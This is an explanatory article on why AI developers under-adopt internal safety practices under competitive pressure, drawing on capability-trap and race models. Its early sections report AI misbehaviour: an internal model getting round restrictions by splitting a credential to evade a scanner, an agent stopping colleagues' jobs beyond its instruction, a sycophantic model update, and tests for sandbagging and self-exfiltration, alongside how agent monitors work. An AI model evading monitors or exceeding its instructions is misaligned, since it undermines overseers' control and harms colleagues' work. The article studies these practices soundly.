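# Adoption of internal safety practices by AI developers under competitive pressure

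## What internal safety practices are and what it means to adopt them

Internal safety practices are routines that an AI developer runs inside the company to find or reduce harm from its own models. Examples include testing a model before employees may use it and giving reviewers the power to stop a launch. Companies mostly decide for themselves how much of this to do. Every practice takes staff, computing power or time now, to prevent a harm that might never have happened anyway. That gives companies a reason to do too little, and the reason is stronger when rivals are close behind.

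The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), includes models no more than a year behind the best. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine firms on safety in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in Europe. The list is generous because the institute, a nonprofit, wanted to include every leading region and kept DeepSeek although the company had no top-ten model that April. Many of these firms publish a safety framework, which states the risks the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by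 Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since published their own. Most such measures remain voluntary, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

### Five practices

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do things such as break into computer systems or copy itself to other machines. Developers have mostly tied these tests to public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that this is too late. Crash tests before sale work for cars because the danger falls mainly on the customer, whereas an AI model can do damage while only the developer's employees have access to it. Some models are also never released, so a test required only before release would never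 be run on them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos line.

In February 2026, Anthropic for the first time required a check before broad internal use of a model. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually skilled at finding software flaws. Anthropic was concerned that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do damage from inside company systems. For 24 hours, the company limited the model to a small testing group and kept it out of its agentic tools, which let a model act on computers by itself. Alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They looked for skill at evading safeguards, deliberate underperformance on capability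 tests, and any tendency to steal the model's own files. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block. The check took specialists' time and made other employees wait a day. With earlier models, employees could start as soon as checks during training suggested a version was ready.

The check found some faults, such as invented steps in the model's work, but missed the worst. In later internal use, an early version was asked to stop one evaluation job and stopped all similar jobs, including those of colleagues, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic says the check missed this partly because time was short and testers concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic still went further than OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on its model only after broad internal use had begun.

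Monitoring a company's own AI agents is meant to catch what such tests miss. At OpenAI, a second model reviews internal coding agents' actions and written reasoning, and raises an alert when an action seems to go against the user's intent or company rules. Two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents, review the important cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of agent sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and none at the highest level. The system requires reviewers' time as well as computing power, because the monitor is itself a frontier-class model running at maximum reasoning effort.

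Adopting a safety practice can mean temporarily losing the use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that kept getting round restrictions. In one case it split an access credential in two so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and only then restored limited access. The blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that withdrawing this "well loved system" came "at expense to internal acceleration".

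Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft by criminals, foreign states or insiders. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security engineers do the work, but every limit on access also slows the researchers who need it for their jobs. The highest levels of security are very expensive. RAND, a research organisation, grades security in levels, the fourth of which would protect against theft by state-level attackers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer treats that level as something to do alone and now lists it as a recommendation to the whole industry. They add that the official who led the revision thinks the fifth level is not currently possible. The Future of Life Institute could not grade companies' spending on security because firms rarely disclose it.

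In a launch review, someone with the authority to refuse a launch examines the test results, and a refusal can delay the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how much such a review depends on which findings can block a launch. In April 2025, when OpenAI was about to update the model behind ChatGPT, its blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used measurements of the model's own misbehaviour mainly to track progress. Some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but the numerical tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked it, so OpenAI launched. The update flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI conceded that launching "was the wrong call" and made such behaviour a reason to block future launches. A review also depends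 on whether executives can override a refusal. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the wishes of executives.

The last practice, a channel for staff concerns, needs little equipment. Employees report a problem, and somebody outside their chain of command investigates. Anthropic, for instance, lets staff anonymously flag possible breaches of its safety framework. The channel takes investigators' time, and leaders give up some control over bad news, even in the week before a launch. In return, decision-makers are more likely to learn of faults that engineers already know about. The company can also use the reports to check its other practices. OpenAI compared its monitor's alerts with what employees had reported separately and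 found that the monitor had flagged every case. But a channel doesn't work if employees are afraid to use it. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Four stages of adoption

A company can truthfully claim to "have" any of these practices at very different degrees of seriousness. It helps to separate four stages:

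1. **Announced.** The company has said, publicly or to its staff, that it will do this.
2. **Staffed.** Particular people have the time, computing power and authority to do it.
3. **Carried out.** They do it as described.
4. **Kept up under a deadline.** They still do it when that would move a date somebody cares about.

Adoption, in the sense that matters for preventing harm, means reaching the fourth stage. Most public evidence does not show that companies have reached it. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how fully they had implemented their safety frameworks, OpenAI said implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said it was substantially complete, and Google DeepMind said it was complete. The institute could not check these answers, and the top answer on its scale corresponds only to the third stage. A firm can also reach "complete" more easily with a modest framework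 than with a demanding one.

Practices can fail at the third stage even without a deadline. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A software setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had announced and built the safeguard, but for eleven months nobody noticed that some traffic bypassed it. The company later searched the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and disclosed the lapse itself.

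An invented case illustrates the fourth stage. A developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. Its published policy requires two weeks of dangerous-capability tests before general staff get access, and a review board can block the launch. Eight people run the tests, and they followed the full procedure for the last two models. The schedule allows five weeks between the end of training and the launch: two for tests, two for staff trials and fixes, and one for the board. Training finishes three weeks late, but the chief executive keeps the launch date because a rival has announced a launch for the same week.

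With two weeks left, the head of product proposes that the testers take four days and run the remaining tests after release, that staff get the model immediately so engineers can prepare it, and that the board decide on interim results. Nobody repeals the policy, which stays on the website. The eight testers keep their jobs, and some testing takes place. But employees use the model before anyone has tested it, and the board approves it before the final results are in. From outside, this launch looks like the previous two. Those launches gave no evidence about the fourth stage, because both models were ready on time and the policy had never delayed the company by even a day.

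Cases in which a safety practice delayed a developer's work are better evidence of adoption than written policies. In summer 2026, after a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training runs for two weeks. It also held back some larger runs until late August while it tightened security and monitoring. These delays are weaker evidence about routine practice, since a company that stops training after an incident may still cut tests short when it is merely behind schedule.

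### Competition on speed

The rival in the invented case matters because of what the two firms compete for. When firms compete on price, the one that charges less wins customers, and a safety practice is an added expense that a firm can recover through savings elsewhere or slightly higher prices. When they compete on quality, the better product wins, and testing may even help because it finds defects that customers would have disliked. When they compete on speed, much of the reward goes to whichever firm first releases a product or reaches a capability. A safety practice then takes up calendar time, and extra spending can recover only part of that time.

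All three happen at once in AI, and they affect different practices. Monitoring mostly uses computing power and can run alongside other work, so pressure on price and budgets threatens it most. Pressure on speed threatens tests that must finish before anyone may use the model, especially when a firm's lead is small. A two-week test is a minor delay for a firm six months ahead, but it may erase the lead of a firm one week ahead. Anthropic has stated this reasoning explicitly. By Williams and Freund's summary, it holds that a developer that slows down to add safeguards while others do not falls behind and leaves the lead to less responsible companies.

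### Too little by whose standard?

A company may adopt too few safety practices for its own good or too few for society's, and the two are easy to confuse. Let *c* be what a practice costs the firm, including the cost of delay, *f* the expected loss it prevents for the firm over the long run, and *e* the expected loss it prevents for everyone else. The practice benefits the firm if *f* > *c* and, to a first approximation, benefits society if *f* + *e* > *c*.

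Suppose a test costs $10 million and saves the firm an expected $15 million in withdrawn products, lawsuits and lost customers. A firm that skips it is acting against its own financial interest, and the reason must lie inside the firm. Its managers may be due to move on before the loss arrives, nobody may be able to measure the benefits, or staff may doubt that leaders mean what they promise. The firm may also be in a capability trap, in which pressure for output takes time away from prevention and so creates more pressure later. Now suppose the same test saves the firm only $4 million but saves outsiders $60 million. The firm is then better off financially if it skips the test. The $60 million is an external cost, which is harm that falls on people other than the firm whose decision caused it. Better management will not make the firm count that harm, but law, liability or an agreement among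 rivals might.

Part of *c* is the competitive position a firm loses to its rivals when a practice slows it down. Rivals largely gain what the firm loses, so a two-week delay usually harms society less than it harms the firm, which widens the gap between the two standards. Anthropic's argument would narrow the gap, because the delay does some harm of its own if the rival who gains is more careless.

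### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting too little adoption, and for trust as a partial remedy, runs as follows.

1. The costs of internal safety practices come at once, and everyone in the firm can see them.
2. The benefits come late and are uncertain. When a practice works, nothing happens, and nobody can be sure that anything would have.
3. Rivals compete on speed, so a delay costs a firm its position as well as its time. If a few weeks seldom change who leads, this premise is weak.
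4. Therefore firms adopt fewer practices than would serve society, and often fewer than would serve themselves.
5. Trust between leaders and staff can reduce the shortfall. Employees who believe that a careful delay will not count against them are more likely to report the fault or finish the test. This bears most directly on the firm's own standard; it touches the harm to outsiders only so far as the people inside care about it and have some say.

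## Immediate costs and delayed, uncertain benefits

The benefit of a safety practice may arrive years later, may never arrive, may be undetectable when it does, and may go mostly to people outside the company. People often call all four problems "short-termism", but a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Four separate problems

*Delay* is the time between paying for a practice and benefiting from it. Delay alone does little harm. The test in the earlier example costs $10 million and saves the firm $15 million. If the saving comes three years later and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, it is worth about $11.3 million today, so the test is still worth running. Delay causes problems when the people deciding care less than the firm does about what happens later, for instance because they expect to have left by then.

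*Uncertainty* means nobody knows whether the harm will happen. A firm that knew the odds could multiply them by the size of the loss, as insurers do. But firms mostly learn the odds from experience, and they have little experience of rare events.

*Invisibility* means that even afterwards nobody can point to the harm that the practice prevented. It is easy to confuse with uncertainty, but a firewall that logs every attack it blocks has a visible benefit even though that benefit is uncertain. Some AI developers' practices have more visible benefits than others. Testing a model before internal use produces a list of faults, and monitoring produces alerts, but strict control of access to model weights may deter thieves from ever trying, and this leaves no record.

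*External cost*, the harm to outsiders, doesn't enter the firm's accounts unless a court, a regulator or an angry public puts it there.

Delay, uncertainty, invisibility and external cost could each hold back safety practices even in a firm with no rivals. The first three matter because real firms are not perfectly run. A monopoly whose managers stayed for thirty years, knew the true odds and could see every accident they averted would adopt any practice that saved the firm more than it cost. It would still skip a practice whose cost exceeded the firm's own savings, however much the practice saved everyone else, so external cost affects even a perfectly run firm. Rivals make lost time more damaging, which is the subject of race models, but under-adoption can begin without competition.

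People neglect prevention even when the danger is to themselves. Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, note that workers' caution in routine work depends largely on what supervisors reward and press for, rather than on self-preservation. They attribute this to people's tendency to give too little weight to delayed outcomes, to rare or uncertain ones, and to effects on others. In their view, effective safety programmes reward careful conduct frequently and immediately, and by enough to outweigh what people gain by cutting corners.

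The effect of invisibility is harder to isolate. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, and estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. The benefits of preparedness are also delayed and uncertain, so invisibility can't be the only cause. However, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor conclude in later research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, that voters value preparedness more than legislators assume. If so, part of the shortfall in preparedness comes from legislators' mistaken belief about what will earn them credit. Managers could make the same mistake about their own superiors, and that would be easier to correct than a real lack of interest among those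 superiors.

### The capability trap

Much of the thinking about how sensible people come to neglect prevention goes back to *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), whose title quotes an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman had carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, semiconductors and telecommunications, mostly to find out why programmes to improve quality or maintenance so often failed.

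In Repenning and Sterman's model, output is the number of hours people work multiplied by the capability of the process, which is the usable output per hour. Maintenance, training and the search for root causes build capability slowly, and it declines as machines wear out and procedures become outdated. Managers compare output with a target, which was nearly always higher in the firms they studied. Four feedback loops determine what happens next.

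The obvious response to a gap in output is the *work harder* loop, in which managers press people to work more, output rises, and the gap narrows. One project manager, for example, had to phone his boss every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. Longer hours raise output only while people keep working them.

In the *work smarter* loop, managers respond to the same gap by giving people time to improve the process. A better process makes every later hour more productive, but the gain is delayed. Improving the yield of a simple machine takes a few months, while improving how a company develops products can take several years.

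Because hours are limited, people who have already given up their breaks and evenings can spend more time on output only by spending less on improvement. Capability then decays, the gap widens, the pressure grows, and people cut improvement further. This *reinvestment* loop can also run the other way, when a better process closes the gap and frees time for more improvement.

The *shortcuts* loop explains why capability so often declines. Skipping upkeep frees hours at once, but capability takes time to decay. During this grace period, a machine that missed its service keeps running, and the firm gets extra output while saving on maintenance. Similarly, a software engineer who skips documentation sees no drawback until she comes back weeks later to fix bugs. Shortcuts close the current performance gap but reduce reinvestment in capability, which opens a wider gap later. Repenning and Sterman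 call this combination the capability trap.

Two simulations of a hypothetical process began from the same starting point. In one, people shifted time towards output, and performance rose immediately, then sank below its original level as capability declined. In the other, people shifted time towards improvement, and performance fell at first but later settled at a permanently higher level. The simulations show that the loops can produce this pattern, but not how common it is.

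For example, a team might have 100 hours a week and spend 20 of them on upkeep, which holds its capability at 1.0. The other 80 hours yield 80 units of output. If the manager stops upkeep, the team can spend all 100 hours on output, but its capability falls by 2% a week, so output in week *n* is 100 × 0.98ⁿ. The grace period, during which output stays above the original 80 units, lasts 11 weeks.

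| Week | Capability | Output that week (80 with upkeep) | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 98.0 | +18 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 92.2 | +60 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 85.1 | +91 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 80.1 | +96 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 78.5 | +95 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 72.4 | +73 |
| 22 | 0.64 | 64.1 | −2 |

Output stays above 80 units a week for eleven weeks, then falls below that level. If the manager's superiors review output every eight weeks, the first review shows 731 units instead of the usual 640. A manager who moves on at that point leaves with an excellent record. The second review, four months after the decision, shows 622 units, only 3% below normal.

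If the manager restores the 20 hours of upkeep after week 16, output immediately drops from 72 to about 58. If those hours again add 0.02 to capability each week, as they did when they offset the decay, the team needs about a year to get back even to 72. Anyone who judged upkeep by its first few months would conclude that it doesn't work.

### What happened in chemical plants, a refinery and software

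DuPont discovered in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leading chemical companies, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. In Repenning and Sterman's explanation, cuts to maintenance budgets fall on planned work because broken equipment has to be repaired. Breakdowns then multiply and draw still more mechanics away from planned work. To break this cycle, a plant has to pay for both repairs and prevention, and take working machines out of service, before anything improves.

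A DuPont team turned a model of this process into a role-playing game, in which employees ran an imaginary plant and experienced the bad months in an afternoon or two. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures grew by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, the time between failures grew by 5% and costs rose by 7%. The plants that joined may have had keener managers, but most accounts of this kind have no comparison group. DuPont then cut staff across the company, which limited its ability to extend the programme.

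BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 to 58 months, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop a waste of butane, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to solve the problem for eight years. The Lima figures come largely from trade-conference presentations, and BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which gave the remaining workers an unusual reason to try hard. Even so, the delay in fixing the butane problem is hard to explain unless people believed they had no time.

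Software provides better data on the same order of events. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code. After two months that gain was gone, but warnings from automated code checks remained about 30% higher and the code about 42% more complex. Increases in either slowed later work, but they explain only part of the slowdown, because the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers also stopped using the tool. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current coding agents.

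It is less clear how far the trap extends beyond such settings. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper, applies the idea to mass transit, foster care and health care, but only as an initial assessment, and it calls for deeper research.

### How managers come to blame the staff

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, argue that managers tend not to work this out with experience, but to learn the opposite. They drew on 64 interviews about two improvement programmes in the electronics division of an American carmaker.

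Psychology partly explains why even diligent, sensible people repair defective products before they look for the cause. Defective parts pile up in everybody's way, while the cause may be hidden inside a machine. An extra hour of work also has a more certain result than an hour of investigation, and people like to rescue what they have already paid for.

The rest has to do with what managers can see. In an example from the 2001 article, output falls short by the equivalent of six hours per worker per week. Managers decide that people aren't trying and increase the pressure. Workers find two hours by giving up breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and process improvement. Managers see six hours' worth of extra output and credit all of it to greater effort, though only two hours came from it. This seems to confirm their belief that people weren't trying. When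 capability later declines and output slips, they conclude that people have slacked off again.

Staff help to sustain the error by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's fault would be discovered first. When managers discover the tricks, they have real evidence that their staff mislead them. They then tighten the controls, which makes more tricks necessary. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error, meaning a false belief about the workforce that managers make true by acting on it.

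The same thing could happen after the 1 June launch in the earlier example. If nothing goes wrong, the head of product may decide that the ten days cut from testing were unnecessary. That conclusion is easier to reach if the testers don't say what they skipped.

One executive led both programmes at the carmaker. The first, meant to speed up manufacturing, cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, meant to speed up product development, missed most of its objectives. Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to the delay before results appeared. In the factories, results came within months, so the pressure eased and nobody doubted what had caused the improvement. Development projects took more than three years. Engineers had to learn new tools and document their work on top of their normal jobs, with no early success, and managers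 blamed the engineers' lack of discipline.

The evidence comes from two programmes at one company and relies on people's accounts after the fact. Product development may also be harder to improve than the movement of parts through a factory. But others could test the explanation. If it is right, the trap should be more common where improvements take longer to produce benefits, where more other things change in the meantime, and where people have less slack. An AI developer that replaced its models every few months and kept its testers fully booked would meet the last two conditions.

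### Why ten clean releases prove little

A rare accident may not happen at all during the years in which a manager is forming an opinion of a safety practice. Suppose the practice cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1% per release. A firm that uses it has a 90% chance of ten releases in a row without a serious incident (0.99¹⁰), compared with 82% for a firm that skips it (0.98¹⁰). The practice halves the risk per release, but both firms will most likely see no serious incidents over those ten releases.

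A manager who has dropped the practice might think it equally likely that the risk of an incident at each release is now 2% or still 1%. After ten releases without an incident, a manager who reasons perfectly would lower the probability of the 2% risk only from 50% to 47%, which is the wrong direction if the risk has doubled. Telling the two risks apart by a common statistical standard (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level) would take more than 2,000 releases with the practice and as many without it, which is more than any developer is likely to have.

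Watching other firms doesn't help much either. If one firm uses the practice, another skips it, and each makes ten releases, there is a 74% chance that neither has an incident and an 8% chance that only the firm using the practice has one. In the second case, an observer might decide that the practice is useless or even harmful.

The calculation assumes that an incident either happens or doesn't, which leaves out near misses. Firms can learn faster by studying near misses, or by planting faults to see whether a test finds them. But both take staff time, and this work is also easy to cut before a deadline.

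### Why neglect only sometimes ends in disaster

Cutting prevention can be harmful, but most firms that do it don't fail. Accounting studies find that firms that sacrifice some long-term investment to meet earnings forecasts often do well afterwards. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) presents a model that can account for both the harm and the later success.

A firm in the model divides a fixed amount of effort between earning revenue now and building capability. Revenue depends on both current effort and existing capability. Capability grows with the effort put into it and otherwise erodes. One division of effort is best in the long run, and the parameter γ measures how strongly managers depart from it when revenue falls short. At γ = 0, they ignore the shortfall and concentrate on restoring capability. At the highest value, they shift as much effort to earning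 revenue now as it takes to keep revenue steady.

The mathematics becomes simple if revenue depends equally on effort and capability, as in the simulations. Let *x* be the firm's capability as a share of its best long-run level. Leaving out random shocks, the share of effort that goes into revenue is then

*u* = ½ · *x*^(1 − γ), up to a maximum of 1,

and capability changes at a rate proportional to

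2(1 − *u*) − *x*.

Here 2(1 − *u*) is new investment and *x* is erosion. At *x* = 1, half the effort goes into each activity and the two terms cancel, so the firm's capability doesn't change. If γ is 1 or less, a firm that loses capability always recovers. If γ is greater than 1, lost capability makes managers put more effort into revenue, and whether the firm recovers depends on how much it has lost.

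When γ, the strength of managers' reaction to lost capability, is 1.5, a firm whose capability has fallen to half its best level recovers. Managers put 71% of effort into revenue, and the remaining 29% is still enough to outpace erosion. At 30% of the best level, they put 91% into revenue, and the remaining 9% is too little. Capability falls, managers divert still more effort, and the firm collapses. The tipping threshold is about 38% of the best level. Stronger reactions raise the threshold. At γ = 1.75 it is about 72%, so a firm collapses once it has lost more than about 28% of its capability.

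Above the threshold, propping up revenue does almost no long-term harm and looks like good management. In two simulations with γ = 1.5, a firm recovered fully from a temporary 25% drop in revenue, but the same firm collapsed after a 30% drop. Managers get no warning of which outcome to expect. A manager who cut training in one downturn and maintenance in the next, and was praised both times, has learned that cutting works but not where the threshold is.

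When Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model a thousand times for each setting, firms with γ of 1 or less never failed, but most firms with strong reactions in volatile markets did. The aggressive firms that survived were disproportionately lucky, with steady revenue and above-average returns, so they misleadingly looked like good examples to follow. A safety record can mislead in the same way. Rahmandad and colleagues note that long neglect of training and equipment preceded several major industrial accidents and was hard to recognise until the accident happened.

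The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted its threshold to a real firm. It also assumes that managers never change their habits. *Making the Numbers?* acknowledges that this is a simplification, since many managers would notice at some point that capability had become dangerously low. The main result still holds in the later version of the paper, published in *Management Science*. The model describes a single firm with no rivals, and the trouble comes from shocks to revenue and managers' responses to them.

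### Why firms fund research but neglect prevention

Companies spend heavily on things that pay off late or not at all. Drug companies run trials for years, and some frontier developers did research for years before they had much to sell. Delay and uncertainty alone therefore may not explain why a firm would hold back on safety practices.

Companies fund less long-term research than they might. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams found that private cancer research favors treatments for late-stage cancer, which need shorter trials, over early-stage treatments and prevention. But patents last for a fixed term, and longer trials use up more of it, so even a perfectly patient company would favor shorter projects. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of impatience than it may seem.

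Firms fund research even though its benefits are delayed and uncertain, so those two features can't by themselves explain why safety practices are neglected. But successful research produces something people can see, such as a drug or a more capable model. The firm owns at least part of the result, and the inventors get the credit. When prevention succeeds, the problem never occurs, so there is little for anyone to see. In the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, people who had rescued troubled projects were promoted, and they then favoured others like themselves. Invisibility therefore seems to matter more than explanations based on short-termism would suggest. If so, delay and uncertainty should be less of an obstacle for safety practices whose results people can see and count.

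Pressure for quick results may also be good for a firm on balance. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* argues that owners tolerate this pressure because it disciplines managers and raises the firm's value, even though it reduces research that would have benefited society more than the firm. Safety work could be reduced in the same way. A hard deadline stops some managers from wasting time, and owners who can't tell wasted time from preventive work may accept a deadline that cuts both.

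### Where the comparison with upkeep breaks down

Maintaining a pump benefits the firm that does it, which is why a firm in the capability trap would be better off outside it. DuPont could finance more maintenance with the money it saved by avoiding breakdowns. Some AI safety work also benefits the company that does it. A company that catches an agent deleting colleagues' jobs protects its own output, and one that finds a serious fault before launch avoids an embarrassing withdrawal.

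Other safety work never benefits the firm. Suppose the team in the worked example keeps its 20 hours of upkeep and spends another 10 hours on tests that protect only outsiders. Its output is 70. If it drops the tests, output rises to 80 and stays there, so a manager looking only at output would never find a reason to bring them back. Checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may be largely work of this kind, unless the company expects to bear the blame.

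Firms seem to take more care when they bear more of the harm themselves. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a study in which American firms that just met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts had workplace injury rates about 12% higher than other firms. Among those firms, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee produced more, which is consistent with less training and faster work. The link between narrowly meeting or beating forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raised the employer's insurance costs more, in highly unionised industries, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

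These are correlations, and troubled firms may both struggle to meet forecasts and have more injuries. Investor attention also doesn't always work against safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, especially where unions and internal oversight are weak. Managers have a reason to cut corners on safety to meet an earnings target, but doing so is harder to hide from analysts who ask about injuries.

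## How competition on speed changes the choice

A firm with no rivals can also neglect prevention, but it loses only time when it stops to run a test. A firm with a close rival may also lose its place, and how likely that is depends on how careful the rival is. Race models represent this dependence as a game in which each player decides how much care to take while trying to finish first.

### Two firms and one prize

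Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100 to whoever gets there first and nothing to the other. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, but a fast winner has a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, compared with 5% for a careful winner.

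If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one is fast, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and its careful rival 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19. If both are fast, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

| Expected payoff to a firm that is... | if its rival is careful | if its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| fast | 64 | 40 |

Each firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 40 each. Both would get 47.5 if they were careful, because each would still win half the time and the chance of disaster would be 5% instead of 20%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

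Both firms in the example know the exact odds, and any disaster would follow at once. Neither firm is short-sighted or misinformed, so a firm could solve every problem of delay, uncertainty and invisibility and still cut its tests.

The result depends on how much speed helps. Whatever its rival did, a firm would earn more by being careful if a fast firm beat a careful one only 57% of the time, but more by rushing if the figure were 60%. The result also depends on what second place is worth. If the loser earned something whether or not the winner had a disaster, a firm would lose less by coming second, and both firms would choose to be careful once second place was worth more than 70.

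### When a disaster hurts both firms

So far we have assumed that the winner loses its prize in a disaster and the loser is no worse off. A real disaster could hurt both firms, because governments might restrict every developer's models or customers might turn against the whole technology. The people who run the firms might also care about the victims. Suppose, then, that each firm loses *K* if there is a disaster, whichever of them caused it.

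The chance of a disaster is 5% if both firms are careful and 20% if both are fast. If only one is fast, the chance is 17%, because the fast firm wins 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05).

Against a careful rival, a firm that goes fast gains 16.5 in expected prize money and adds 12 percentage points to the risk of disaster. The added risk outweighs the gain once *K* exceeds 16.5 / 0.12 = 137.5. Against a fast rival, a firm that slows down gives up 21 in expected prize money and lowers the risk by only 3 points, since the rival will probably win anyway. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if *K* exceeds 21 / 0.03 = 700.

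Both firms go fast below 137.5 and are careful above 700. In between, each firm wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends on how confident it is that the other will be careful.

| Cost of a disaster to each firm (*K*) | Confidence in the rival's care that a firm needs before it is careful too |
|---|---|
| 150 | 92% |
| 200 | 67% |
| 300 | 38% |
| 500 | 12% |

At *K* = 200, each firm can expect 37.5 if both are careful and 0 if both are fast. Both firms want to be careful together, but if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will be careful, both go fast because that chance is not quite high enough to make being careful the better choice.

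*K* includes only what the firms themselves lose. Suppose a disaster makes each firm lose 100 and outsiders lose 10,000 in total. Both firms go fast, and the extra 15 percentage points of risk add 1,500 to outsiders' expected losses, which is fifteen times the prize. Confidence in the rival wouldn't help, because at *K* = 100 a firm does better by going fast even if it is certain that the other will be careful.

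### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. When µ is large, differences in capability decide most races, so a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

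A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The two-firm example without *K* has an enmity of 1, since a firm gets nothing whether its rival succeeds or a disaster happens. Adding *K* has the same effect as lowering enmity. With a prize of 100, a *K* of 100 corresponds to an enmity of one half, because losing the race is then half as bad as a disaster.

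The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The extra risk of disaster, ε, matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

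*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

More rivals mean less safety because *n* is in the denominator. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, but each cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they need to. If everyone's capability is public, the winner sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team, at *s* = lead / *e*, which is just low enough to make overtaking it unattractive. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

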